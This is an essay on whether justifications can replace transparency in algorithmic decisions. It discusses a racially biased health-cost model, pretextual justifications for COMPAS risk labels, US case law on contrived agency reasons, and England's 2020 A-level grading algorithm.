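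The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated closing this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff for automatic selection with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of patients selected automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

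The problem arose because the developers had trained the model to predict next year's medical costs, although the programme was meant for people with complex health needs. The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including the effects of poverty on access to care, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases. Accurate predictions of cost therefore understated Black patients' needs. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, the highest-risk group was 14.1 per cent Black if the model predicted total cost and 26.7 per cent if it predicted flare-ups of chronic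 conditions.

Savulescu and his co-author describe the algorithm as fully transparent, but say this showed only how it calculated expected costs, not whether help should go to those in greatest need. If help should go to those who would benefit most, and Black patients use less care even when they have insurance, then cost might be a fair proxy after all. They are right that no fact about the model can settle who should get help.

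But the study also shows how much a causal fact can contribute. Obermeyer and colleagues had the model's inputs, its outputs and the quantity it was trained to predict, and they stress that without such access researchers can only guess why a disparity arises. Researchers might have learned very little from the weights alone, since race was not an input and the cost predictions were accurate. The crucial fact was that the developers chose cost as the target. That choice is part of a causal explanation of every score, but people can find out about it without examining the model's internals.

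Before the study, a hospital could have sincerely told a Black patient that it gave extra help to those in greatest need and that others needed it more. The norm is a good one, but the claim that others needed more help would have been false for many patients. Comparing patients' health was enough to expose this, which supports step 5. Correcting it, however, required knowing the target. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data from more than 3.5 million patients. According to *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, a Chicago Booth article, it then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health, which reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure.

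### Four purposes of transparency

Savulescu and his co-author consider four things people want from transparency: fair procedures, the ability to plan, grounds for a challenge, and trust.

They raise the main worry about fairness themselves. In their example, Sam, a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, is refused a loan because his score is below 720. The bank typically rejects similar white applicants only when their scores fall below about 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so each refusal looks well founded. They reply that auditors can find the inconsistency by comparing the stated justifications, without looking inside the model. They also argue that looking inside would not settle the matter, because past injustice has affected people's wealth and income, so even a fair model that predicts repayment will tend to use race or proxies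 for it.

This is a reasonable plan for auditors, who can see all the justifications, but Sam can see only his own. The plan also assumes that the stated grounds will conflict, but false justifications are easy to produce and could cite a different ground for each applicant.

A second reply concerns the banker rather than the model. Suppose she refuses everyone below 700, and the model's threshold for Indian applicants later turns out to have been 710, but no Indian applicant scored between 700 and 710. They think the procedure was still fair, because the banker applied the same standard to everyone. This is plausible, but if the procedure was fair because she *based* her decisions on that standard, its fairness depends on a causal fact about her. They suggest that even this may be too much to require, since when bankers work without software, we check only that their stated grounds are reasonable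 and consistent, not whether those grounds actually led to their decisions.

The argument about planning is that stated standards guide people better than the workings of an imperfect model do. Sam can try to improve his credit score, but he can't stop being Black. But meeting the standard helps him only if the banker overrules the model when it is wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues provide some evidence on how far people correct a score. Of the patients who joined the hospital's programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the sickest among them would have given 26.9 per cent. These doctors had information from patients' records but no written argument to assess, so Justifiable AI might have helped them. Until someone shows that it does, an applicant has good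 reason to want to know what affects the score.

They hold that people should be able to challenge a decision only for failing to meet the relevant norms, and that how the model reached it normally has no bearing on this. That would be right if the norms always picked out a single correct decision. But on their own account, a bank could reasonably set its threshold at 660 or 720, so it could reasonably accept or refuse someone with a score of 680. Suppose that any place from 45th to 60th would be defensible for Tom, because the norms leave open exactly how to weigh need against life expectancy. If a typing error moves him from 46th to 57th, someone can still write a sound justification for 57th place, even though he lost eleven places by mistake. He needs the record of his inputs to discover the error. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) makes the general point that a person cannot contest a rule,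 an input or an authority that nobody recorded.

Their argument about trust has the same gap. They claim that transparency does not make a model more reliable, while justifications can make the whole process more reliable, because a defence of a wrong output will contain a false statement or bad inference that an expert can catch. But in the defence of Tom's 57th place, every fact could be true and every inference valid, because the argument did not include the mistake.

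### Reliability and persuasive arguments

Others doubt that a written argument is needed. In *Beyond transparency: computational reliabilism as an externalist epistemology of algorithms*, Durán (2025) holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from outside the algorithm: its technical performance, the scientific practice behind it and its acceptance by a competent community. We trust microscopes for similar reasons. *Grounds for trust* (2019) presents an earlier version of the theory for computer simulations.

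Durán does not think accuracy on a test is enough for justification. He discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people without criminal convictions and the rest of people who were wanted or convicted. It sorted the two groups with a reported accuracy of about 95 per cent. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and trained it again, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that the network had found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of their face.

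His theory concerns belief, and a reliable forecast of Tom's survival does not establish that survival should decide who gets a kidney. Babic and colleagues point out that people trust paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works. But everyone agrees on what a painkiller is for. No trial can show that a queue reliably puts patients in the right places until someone has said what makes a place right, and a justification has to defend that standard. Savulescu and his co-author add the example of a prisoner refused parole because a psychiatrist with an excellent record predicts that she will reoffend. The psychiatrist's record may be a good reason to believe the prediction, but the prisoner will still want to know how it could be true that she is dangerous.

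They also consider a case where two systems disagree. System A is right 99 per cent of the time but gives no arguments, while System B is right 80 per cent of the time and always gives one. They argue that B's argument might contain decisive evidence that this is one of A's rare mistakes, so following A is less obviously right than it seems.

We can calculate how strong that evidence would have to be. Suppose the question has a yes or no answer and the systems make mistakes independently. The chance that A is right and B is wrong is 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.198, and the chance that B is right and A is wrong is 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008. When they disagree, the odds therefore favour A by about 25 to 1. B's argument should change our minds only if B would be more than 25 times as likely to produce an argument like it when right as when wrong. The argument's fluency doesn't help meet that standard, because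 B writes fluently in either case, but a laboratory result that we can verify and that was missing from A's data might be strong enough.

Savulescu and his co-author accept that a fluent bad argument may persuade people, but reply that good arguments still have force and that developers can reduce the danger by making the first model as reliable as possible. They also think people are better at finding mistakes in other people's reasoning than in their own, which is why we have peer review. This is a good reason to give Justifiable AI to doctors. It is less reassuring for patients, because someone reading a letter from a hospital is not usually an expert whose job is to find fault, as a peer reviewer is.

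### The fair queue and the red sports car

Babic and colleagues use another kidney example to argue that understanding an algorithm is not enough for trusting it. A simple, transparent algorithm ranks patients by legitimate factors and weighs them properly, except that driving a red sports car reduces a patient's likelihood of a fair allocation by a tenth. Everyone can understand this algorithm, but nobody who understands it should trust it. That is correct, but the example counts against step 4, because people lose trust in the algorithm when they learn that the car affects the result, which is a causal fact. Babic and colleagues say in a note that understanding can be enough for *dis*trust.

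Now suppose the rule is hidden inside an opaque model, and Tom drives a red sports car. The penalty lowers his score by a tenth, from 80 to 72, and six patients have scores in between, so he drops from 51st to 57th. The hospital can defend his place by describing the needs and prospects of the patients above him. If the norms allow some choice in how to weigh these, it can probably defend placing him behind those six. Everything it tells him may be true, even though he lost six places because of his car.

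Causal facts also matter in their other examples. Suppose doctors in a flu outbreak treat the sickest patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The rule can stay if this happens because the white patients are sicker, but it may need to change if it happens because illness is harder to identify in Black patients. Babic and colleagues themselves say that the answer depends on *why* the imbalance occurs.

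They also describe a queue in which fifty white patients in their fifties and in poor health take the first fifty places, and fifty healthy Black patients in their twenties take the rest. They find this hard to justify, but suggest that one might defend it if the places had been drawn at random. Whether anyone held a lottery is a fact about how the queue came about. (A fair lottery would put all the white patients first about once in 10²⁹ draws, so the hospital would need very good records.)

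Babic and colleagues could reply that they never excluded such facts. They allow a justification to rest on the process as well as the outcomes, and they think an institution that switches from treating the sickest patients to treating the poorest should be open about the change and the reason for it. Step 5 still holds on this reply, since nobody has to inspect the model's internals. But step 6 no longer follows, because Tom's right to a justification now includes a right to some explanation. He has to be able to find out which rule put him in 57th place.

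Someone acting for Tom could find the penalty by running his file through the system twice, with and without the car. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) recommends such counterfactual tests because they show how an algorithm behaves without disclosing its proprietary internals. A tester who did not suspect the car could change each input in turn. With 200 yes-or-no inputs, this would take 200 extra runs. If the penalty applied only when two particular inputs were changed together, finding it could take nearly 20,000.

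## How a discriminatory risk score could be defended case by case

Few defendants can run their own file through a system twice. They usually get one decision and at most one reason for it, which comes from the institution that made the decision. Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, tested how far such a reason can be trusted if the institution is acting in bad faith.

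Zhou and Joachims used records published by the news organisation ProPublica on 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, who received COMPAS scores before trial in 2013 and 2014. The records show whether each person reoffended within two years. Removing traffic offences and incomplete or doubtful entries left 6,172 cases. They used 4,937 of these as a reference set, which stood for public records that anyone could check, and the other 1,235 as the people awaiting a decision.

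An acceptable justification had to be simple, verifiable and relevant. It was simple if it mentioned at most two facts about the defendant (three in a second run), and verifiable if it passed a standard statistical test on the reference set. It was relevant if it fit the defendant's record and supported the decision. Every justification took the form "people with these facts on file are significantly more (or less) likely to reoffend than defendants in general." The institution could cite three counts of juvenile offences, the number of prior convictions, whether the current charge was a felony, and what the charge was. It could not cite race, sex or age, because that would look unethical or illegal.

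### One defendant, two justifications

In this invented example, a defendant named Leon has no prior convictions and faces a felony charge. In the reference set, 45 per cent of people reoffended (95 per cent confidence interval about 43.6 to 46.4). Of the 3,000 people charged with a felony, 50 per cent reoffended (about 48.2 to 51.8). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference counts as significant. If a system labels Leon high risk, the institution can tell him that people charged with felonies are significantly more likely to reoffend.

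Another 1,600 people in the set had no prior convictions, whatever their charge, and only 30 per cent of them reoffended. That difference is significant as well. If the system labels Leon low risk, the institution can cite his clean record instead.

Zhou and Joachims attribute their results to the multiple comparisons problem, in which someone who runs enough statistical tests will find some significant results by chance. With six variables, there are 21 ways to describe a defendant using one or two of them, and he cannot know how many the institution tried before choosing. But Leon's two justifications are true and rest on large groups, so they don't depend on chance and would pass a stricter test. Their flaw is that each omits the fact the other uses. If 35 per cent of the 900 people with both a felony charge and a clean record reoffended, the fuller description would support a low-risk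 label, and an institution that wanted to defend a high-risk one would not use it.

Zhou and Joachims tried this on four systems. The first used COMPAS's own labels. The second was a racist system that sorted defendants by race and labeled the same proportion high-risk as COMPAS did. The third was perfectly accurate because it used what each person went on to do. The fourth assigned labels at random. The table gives the number of test cases with acceptable justifications on each side, using at most two facts.

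| System | Only for the decision | Only against it | For either decision | Decisions it could defend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original COMPAS | 284 | 105 | 846 | 91.5% |
| Racist | 243 | 146 | 846 | 88.2% |
| Perfectly accurate | 286 | 103 | 846 | 91.7% |
| Random | 182 | 207 | 846 | 83.2% |

In 846 of the 1,235 cases (68 per cent), the institution could defend whichever label it chose. Allowing a third fact raised the number only to 850, because more detailed descriptions fit fewer people and so are less often significant.

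The systems differ only in the other 389 cases, where the records supported just one label. The racist system assigned that label 62 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for COMPAS and 47 per cent for the random system. So whether a label can be justified is some evidence about which system produced it, but that evidence is almost worthless for one defendant. If Leon thinks his label is equally likely to have come from COMPAS or the racist system, an acceptable justification should raise his confidence that it was COMPAS from 50 to 50.9 per cent.

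The perfectly accurate system could not defend all its decisions either. In 103 cases it gave the right label, but every acceptable justification supported the wrong one, as would happen if someone reoffended despite a reassuring record.

### Pooling the justifications

In their second experiment, Zhou and Joachims made all the cases, decisions and justifications public. The institution had to pick one justification for each person, knowing that auditors would look for contradictions. When it had to justify every decision, even if the only acceptable justification supported the opposite one, people who received the same justification usually got the same label: 90 per cent of the time for COMPAS, 89 for the racist system, 91 for the accurate one and 85 for the random one. When it could withhold a justification in such cases, the figure was 100 per cent for all four systems, by design.

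A better test looks at everyone each justification could apply to, including people who received a different one. With at most two facts and silence allowed, an average of 67 per cent of these people had the label it justified under COMPAS, 61 per cent under the racist system, 66 per cent under the accurate one and 49 per cent under the random one. Contradictions were therefore very common, but nearly as common under the accurate system, which never made a mistake. People with the same two facts on file often behave differently, so any simple justification will fit some people who rightly got the opposite label. An auditor who found 61 per cent agreement could not tell whether the system was racist or the justifications were merely short.

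This is a problem for the proposal that auditors detect unequal treatment by comparing stated justifications. Auditors do better if they write the justifications themselves. Zhou and Joachims repeated the test, allowing each justification to cite up to three facts, which could include race.

| System | Agreement without race | Agreement with race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original COMPAS | 67.1% | 68.7% |
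| Racist | 61.7% | 92.3% |
| Perfectly accurate | 66.8% | 68.1% |
| Random | 49.8% | 50.3% |

Zhou and Joachims still consider this kind of evidence ambiguous, because adding race improved the figures for every system. The difference between a jump of 31 points and rises of less than two looks clear partly because their racist system used only race. A system that gave race a small weight alongside criminal history would be much harder to spot. They also note that the comparison needs only the case files and the decisions, so auditors could make it without a right to an explanation.

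The experiment covers less than its title suggests. Its justifications are bare statistical claims, and a judge or a philosopher would want to know why a difference in group averages should count against Leon, and what the institution had to say about his clean record. Zhou and Joachims did not show the justifications to anyone; they assumed that people would accept whatever met the three criteria. The experiment also assumed bad faith, so the 68 per cent does not estimate how often real institutions mislead people. Zhou and Joachims expect that a dataset with more variables would make more decisions defensible. Babic and colleagues cite the experiment in a footnote as part of emerging research on using justifications to make models more trustworthy. That is a strange description of a warning about how easily justifications can be abused.

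### Complaints about what a decision was based on

Leon's felony charge is a weak reason to think he might reoffend. If the racist system labelled him high risk because he is black, the charge did not affect the label. Telling him about the charge does not answer his complaint that the system discriminated against him.

The argument applies to any wrong that consists at least partly in deciding on a certain basis. A normative reason for the decision, however good, can't show that nobody committed such a wrong. An employer might reject a woman because she is a woman and later discover that she lacks a certificate the job requires. He would still have discriminated, even if the missing certificate means he had no duty to hire her.

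She had a claim to fair consideration and didn't get it, even though a fair employer would also have turned her down. That she would have been rejected anyway may well affect what this employer owes her, and she probably has no claim to the job. But his reason for rejecting her also matters to other people, because the next woman to apply may have the certificate and could still be rejected. Similarly, the racist system and a fair one might make the same decision about Leon but different decisions about hundreds of others.

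Pretext is a further wrong because a false account of the institution's grounds misdirects Leon's defence. He might spend his appeal proving that the prosecutor had reduced the charge to a misdemeanour, only for the institution to choose another of the 21 descriptions.

Not every complaint about discrimination depends on what a decision was based on. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs did not use race, and people can object to its effects on Black patients without showing that its developers meant any harm. The evidence for that objection comes from comparing outcomes. Babic and colleagues could also say that a proper justification must cover the whole pattern of decisions, since race showed up in Zhou and Joachims's test only when the whole pattern was examined. But the auditors learn from that pattern that race was driving the labels, which is a causal fact.

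### Knowing that an output is right

Suppose someone doesn't care about basing and wants to know only whether Leon is high risk. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that not knowing how an output arose can be a problem even then. Their example is a doctor who relies on an opaque AI system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. He has evidence that the system is reliable and may well end up with a true belief, but they deny that he has knowledge.

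Their argument starts from the idea that knowledge is incompatible with luck. Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time has a true belief about the time but doesn't know it. Many philosophers explain this with a safety condition, under which a person knows something only if their belief could not easily have been false. Schmidt and colleagues propose a version they call Safety*, which depends on how easily the belief could be false from the believer's own perspective. AI systems can malfunction, the doctor has no way to check this prediction, and a mistake could be very serious for the patient. They argue that from the doctor's perspective, the prediction could therefore easily be wrong, even though the system's record is good.

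The argument is especially persuasive when a belief rests only on a justification like Leon's. In 846 of the test cases, the institution could have produced an acceptable justification for either label, so a reader who accepts any justification that meets the criteria will believe whichever label the system produced. The reader's belief is then no more reliable than the system.

The main reply comes from computational reliabilism, the theory in *Grounds for trust* that reliability is enough to justify belief in a result. Doctors rely on blood tests whose chemistry they could not describe, and any test can fail. If the mere possibility of an undetected failure ruled out knowledge, they would know very little about their patients. The theory does ask for evidence of reliability, and Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, list the four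 sources it recognises: verification and validation, tests of robustness, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. (This is a different Schmidt.)

Schmidt and Blatt broadly accept the theory but make two changes that weaken it as a reply. They argue that the whole process leading to a person's belief has to be reliable, including how that person interprets the output. If a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may take the door as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore give one of them a justified belief and the other an unjustified one. They also argue that the required level of reliability depends on the moral stakes, and they doubt that reliability can replace explanation in every sensitive use. Applied to a decision about prison, their view is close to what Schmidt and colleagues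 say about cancer.

Others ask for explanations more directly. Holm (2023) contrasts two views. On the Validation View, doctors may use an opaque output if the system has passed established tests of safety and reliability. On the Explanation View, which he defends, they also need access to an explanation of why the system produced it. *Critical Engagement* argues that doctors improve their own judgement by assessing an AI model's reasons as they would a colleague's. But if the stated reasons played no part in producing the output, a doctor who finds them convincing has learned little about whether to trust the system next time.

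An explanation helps with knowledge only if it lets someone recognise a fault. Learning that the system had read another patient's scan would do that. A list of proxies might not, because the doctor would still have to know what they stand for and whether they hold for this patient. Schmidt and colleagues are right that opacity can hide a malfunction, but ordinary explanations may not always reveal it. When doctors can later compare predictions with what happened, a long and well-documented record seems to me better evidence. Such a record would not answer Leon's other complaint, because even if race predicted reoffending well enough for someone to *know* that he was high risk, he could still object to being labelled on that basis.

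### Contrived reasons in American public law

Appeal judges usually may not look into a trial judge's motives, but American law takes the basis of a government agency's decision seriously. *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) concerned managers who had bought preferred shares in their company while it was being reorganised. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them convert these into shares of the new company on the same terms as other investors, and said it was following principles that courts had already established. The Supreme Court found that the earlier cases did not support this. The commission also cited its own experience with reorganisations, which might have been a good reason, but the justices would not uphold the order on a ground the commission had not used when it issued the order.

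The case went back to the commission, which reached the same result, this time based on its experience. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1947. Although the managers gained nothing, the rule forced the people with the power to decide to consider the better reason and take responsibility for it, instead of leaving their lawyers to supply it afterwards.

This rule would not stop the institution in Zhou and Joachims's experiment. If the institution printed a sentence about felony charges on Leon's label from the beginning, it would be stating its ground at the time of the decision, but that ground would still be false.

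The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Chief Justice John Roberts held that the evidence before Ross reasonably supported adding the question. But internal records showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. Five justices concluded that the stated reason was contrived and sent the matter back to the Commerce Department. The government dropped the question the following month.

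The decision does not require officials to disclose every motive. Roberts accepted that a court may not reject a stated reason just because an official also had unstated ones, and that judges should normally look beyond the agency's own record only after a strong showing of bad faith. Justice Clarence Thomas thought the decision still went too far. He objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason, and he warned that a suspicious judge could always arrange the facts to suggest a conspiracy. His worry is fair, since nearly every political decision has mixed motives, but Roberts's test requires only that the stated reason be a real one.

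The evidence against Ross came largely from emails and other documents that the government had to hand over during the lawsuit. The defendants in Zhou and Joachims's first experiment would have only their own labels and justifications, which would not give a court grounds to order further disclosure.

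## Whether justifying England's 2020 grading system justified each grade

The regulator published the method England used to grade its school leavers in August 2020, along with a careful defence of it. Nobody needed a lawsuit to find out how the grades were decided, as Wilbur Ross's critics had with his decision on the census. A student could read the method and its defence, suspect no hidden motives, and still think her own grade was wrong, because someone can justify a system without justifying every decision it produces.

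English students take A levels at about 18, usually in three subjects. Grades run from A* down to E, and universities make most offers conditional on particular grades. In March 2020 the government cancelled the exams because of the pandemic. It asked Ofqual, the exams regulator, for substitute grades distributed much as in earlier years. For each subject, teachers sent in the grade they thought each student would most likely have achieved, and ranked the students.

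### From a college's past results to one student's grade

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains how the exam boards turned these rankings into results. Suppose a college has ten physics students in 2020 and had forty over the previous three years. Megan is ranked first, and her teachers have submitted a grade of A* for her.

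The calculation starts with the college's record, c. None of the forty past students got an A*, 10 per cent got an A, 40 per cent got at least a B, and so on.

The next step adjusts the record if this year's class did better or worse than earlier ones in their GCSEs, the exams students take at 16. The boards sorted students nationally into ten bands by average GCSE score and worked out how often each band got each grade in the subject. In Ofqual's example table, 36.1 per cent of students in the top band and 0.5 per cent in the fifth got an A*. Megan is the only student in her class in the top band. At these rates, 4.9 per cent of her class would get an A* (q), compared with 2.1 per cent of the past students (p).

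Because some students have no usable GCSE record, the boards counted only part of this difference. They multiplied it by r, the share of students with a record, using either the past share or the current one, whichever was lower. Here r is 0.9, because nine of the ten current students have one. The predicted share of students with a given grade or better is

P = c + r(q − p)

For an A*, that is 0 + 0.9 × (4.9 − 2.1) = 2.5 per cent.

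| Grade or better | Past students | Adjustment (points) | Prediction for 2020 | Students out of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A* | 0% | +2.5 | 2.5% | 0 |
| A | 10% | +5.5 | 15.5% | 2 |
| B | 40% | +8.2 | 48.2% | 5 |
| C | 77.5% | +8.5 | 86.0% | 9 |
| D | 92.5% | +5.0 | 97.5% | 10 |

The boards then went down the ranking and assigned grades to match these percentages as closely as possible. The percentage for A* works out to a quarter of a student, which rounds to zero, so nobody in the class gets an A* and Megan gets an A.

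In the last step, the boards gave each student an artificial mark, with 100 marks to a grade. They then pooled the marks from all colleges and moved the grade boundaries until the national totals matched a prediction. Megan's mark would be 581, and an A* starts at 600. Suppose the boundaries don't move far enough to change anyone's grade in her class.

Her teachers had proposed A*, A, A, B, B, B, B, C, C and D. The model gives A, A, B, B, B, C, C, C, C and D, so four of the ten students lose a grade, which is close to the national rate. On results day, 13 August, 39.1 per cent of teachers' A-level grades in England came down, according to the Ofqual figures in Schools Week's *A level results 2020* (2020): 35.6 per cent by one grade, 3.3 per cent by two and 0.2 per cent by three. With about 718,000 entries, that is roughly 280,000 grades. About 2 per cent went up. Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020)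 reported that 27.6 per cent of the final grades were an A or A*, compared with 37.7 per cent of the teachers' grades.

These grades lasted four days. On 17 August, the regulator, Ofqual, announced that every student would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one (*Guide to GCSE results for England, 2020*, 2020). Megan therefore got her A*. JCQ (2020), the exam boards' joint body, attributes the change to ministers.

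### What Megan still lacked

The Department for Education had defended the model that August in *Misleading A level claims debunked* (2020), which called teachers' grades "an integral part of the whole process" and pointed out that 60 per cent of them matched the final grade. But a match doesn't show that the teacher's grade affected the final one. In Megan's class six of the ten grades match, yet the model would have produced the same results if her teachers had given everyone a C and kept the same ranking.

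Megan could have seen this herself if her college had given her the ranking, the class's GCSE bands and the past results. Ofqual had told schools not to disclose their judgements to students, so that teachers could make them without undue pressure. With those figures she could also have worked out what would have changed her grade. If two of the forty past students had got an A* instead of an A, the prediction would have been 7.5 per cent, and she would have got an A* too. Better work in physics or better GCSEs would not have helped, because she was already ranked first and in the top GCSE band.

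Megan would also have got an A* in a very small class. Ofqual recognised that a few past results are a poor guide, so it graded each class according to the harmonic mean of its current and past entries, 1/(0.5/n + 0.5/m), where n is the number of current entries and m the number of past ones. If the mean was above 15, the grades came from the model alone. If it was below 5, the teachers' grades stood, and in between the boards blended the two. Ten current and forty past students give a mean of 16. If only two students had taken physics in 2020, the mean would have been 3.8, and Megan would have kept her A*.

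A student could have had a nearly perfect causal explanation of her grade and also read the case for the grading system. Past research suggested that teachers overestimate about a third of grades, get half right and underestimate a sixth, but are better at ranking their students. If Ofqual had awarded the teachers' grades, students with generous teachers would have had an advantage over those with strict ones, and the share of A*s would have risen from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent.

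These are serious reasons for adjusting teachers' grades, but they have very little bearing on whether Megan's physics deserved an A or an A*. The closest thing to a reason for choosing between the two is the national table, in which students in the top band got an A slightly more often than an A* (42.5 per cent against 36.1). But her teachers had seen her work since then, and the model used only one thing they had learned from it, which was that she ranked first. In its executive summary, Ofqual wrote of students who believed they would have done better in an exam: "We will never know." It offered them exams in the autumn.

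### Publishing a design so that people can judge it

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, would not object to the lack of a reason about Megan in particular. They think the public most needs to know why the model judges people by those features at all, and that explanations of single decisions leave this out. They propose "design publicity", which requires deployers to publish four things: the goal of the system and the moral limits on it, how its designers turned these into something measurable, how well it performed in tests, and proof that the deployer applies the same rules to everyone.

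Loi and colleagues give the example of a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The vendor might disclose that it trained the system to make as few mistakes as possible, and that it counted letting in a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan. A security expert could then object that letting in a terrorist is far worse. Loi and colleagues want the published justification to be specific enough that people can argue with it and get it changed, though they don't expect it to convince everyone.

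Ofqual did much of this. It consulted on its aims, and 89 per cent of respondents agreed with them. But its report also gives critics plenty to work with. The first aim was to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved, which is a goal about individuals, while the model predicted how many of each grade a college should get. The tests on 2019 data were impressive at first sight: in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90 per cent of predictions came within one grade of the real result, leaving out colleges with fewer than ten entries. However, these tests assumed that teachers would rank their students correctly. And "within one grade" counts Megan's A as a success even if she would have got an A* in the exam. (Ofqual did use exact matches to choose between models, and found them about as common as agreement between ordinary and senior examiners in a normal year.)

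The small-class rule also raises a fairness problem. The boards applied it consistently, but a student in a class of two could keep a grade that an equally good student in a class of ten lost. Ofqual knew that smaller classes might benefit but saw no way to measure the advantage. It could have offset this generosity by marking larger classes down further, but chose not to. There were also complaints about the model's performance. It was supposed to carry past results forward, but according to Schools Week, more than a third of sixth-form college principals reported that their grades bore "little or no resemblance" to earlier years. On Loi and colleagues' view, anyone may raise such objections, whether or not they lost a grade.

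### Rawls and the request for an exception

Loi and colleagues conclude that if the design survives these objections, all the decisions are justified, including those based on wrong predictions. Their argument comes from John Rawls's theory of procedural justice. Rawls held that people's shares of a society's goods are just if they result from just institutions that officials run consistently and impartially. He judged institutions by what they generally bring about, especially for the worst-off groups, rather than by each separate outcome or only by whether the final distribution fits a pattern such as equal shares.

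Loi and colleagues treat an algorithm as an institution of this kind. Its design goals take the place of Rawls's principles of justice, and its tested performance shows how well it meets those goals. Some mistakes are unavoidable because the information needed to prevent them doesn't exist, costs too much or can't be collected without invading people's privacy. A lender that uses a justified model consistently therefore treats an applicant justly even if it refuses her a loan she would have repaid.

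They also consider someone who accepts the system but asks for an exception in her own case. They reply that an arbitrary exception fails to treat people with equal respect, as when a hospital allocates scarce treatment by lottery but gives it to the head physician's son without a draw. But if everyone who wanted an exception could have one, the algorithm would no longer achieve the goals that justified it. England did something close to this on 17 August, when it restored the teacher's grade for every student whose grade had been lowered and gave up its aim of keeping results in line with earlier years.

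They would tell Megan that her A was just, provided that Ofqual's goals were worth pursuing, the model served them well enough and the boards applied the same rules to every college. She can dispute any of these conditions, but she can't accept all three and still claim an A*.

This conclusion is too strong, and a distinction Rawls himself drew helps to show why. In a fair lottery, the right winner is whoever the procedure picks. A criminal trial, however, is meant to convict the guilty and nobody else. A court may follow every rule and still convict an innocent person, which Rawls called a miscarriage of justice even though nobody was at fault. Ofqual's grades were more like verdicts than lottery prizes, since they were meant to reflect what each student would most likely have achieved. If the evidence about Megan pointed to an A*, her A was wrong by that standard, however consistent the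 boards were.

Loi and colleagues could answer that nobody had time to study hundreds of thousands of students one by one, so it was fair to give Megan the grade that the best available method produced. I think that is right and a good reason to issue the A, but it is a much weaker reason to keep the A once someone has better evidence about her. Exceptions need not be arbitrary or open to everyone, because a published rule could grant a review to anyone with a specified kind of evidence, and reviewers could apply that rule as consistently as the boards applied the model.

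### Contesting one grade under a sound system

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, a paper from August 2026, keep the two issues apart. In their terms, justification concerns the use of a model for everyone it may affect, and the institution has to provide it. Contestability concerns one past decision. It means giving a person information that she can use as a basis for demanding that the institution revoke the decision, or at least review it. Here it is up to her to find the fault. (They acknowledge that not everyone draws the line there: Dishaw holds that a justification must convey the reasons for the particular decision.)

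They describe a model that is sound in general but fails to fit one person. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, which is sensible because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a condition in which people tend to have too much iron. Even if the model is right 95 per cent of the time, he has good evidence that he is among the 5 per cent it gets wrong.

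Megan would need evidence of the same sort. Huang and Grote mention that a school's past results are an imperfect predictor of an individual's grades, but they treat this as a problem with justifying such a model in general, and every student in England could have made that complaint. To contest her own grade, Megan would have to show why her college's past results were a bad guide to her own performance. For example, the college might have replaced its physics teachers two years earlier. Ofqual had decided not to take account of improving colleges because steady trends are rare. In one analysis of GCSE results, only 0.8 per cent of schools and colleges beat the national average change two years running. That is a reason to leave trends out of the model, but Megan's college could still have been one of the exceptions. If she also had mock exam papers that an outside examiner judged to be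 worth an A*, she would have a strong case.

Huang and Grote require only evidence of a serious possibility of error to start a review. Overturning the grade would require more evidence. Her teachers' A* would probably not be enough even for a review, because about four students in ten could also have cited a higher grade from their teachers.

A counterfactual explanation from the exam board might not help Megan much. Many counterfactuals are true at once, and an institution that wants to avoid a dispute can choose a harmless one. Telling her that she would have got an A* in a class of two is accurate but gives her no evidence about her physics. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a caseworker who knows what to look for. Some researchers have built systems to answer individual challenges. Huang and Grote add that people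 can more easily find mistakes in their data, like the typing error that made Tom lose his place in the kidney queue, by checking the record itself.

The autumn exams did not meet this need. Huang and Grote would class them as closer to recourse, which helps someone get a better decision next time. An autumn exam could show what Megan knew by then, but it came too late for most university courses starting that year and did not change the August decision.

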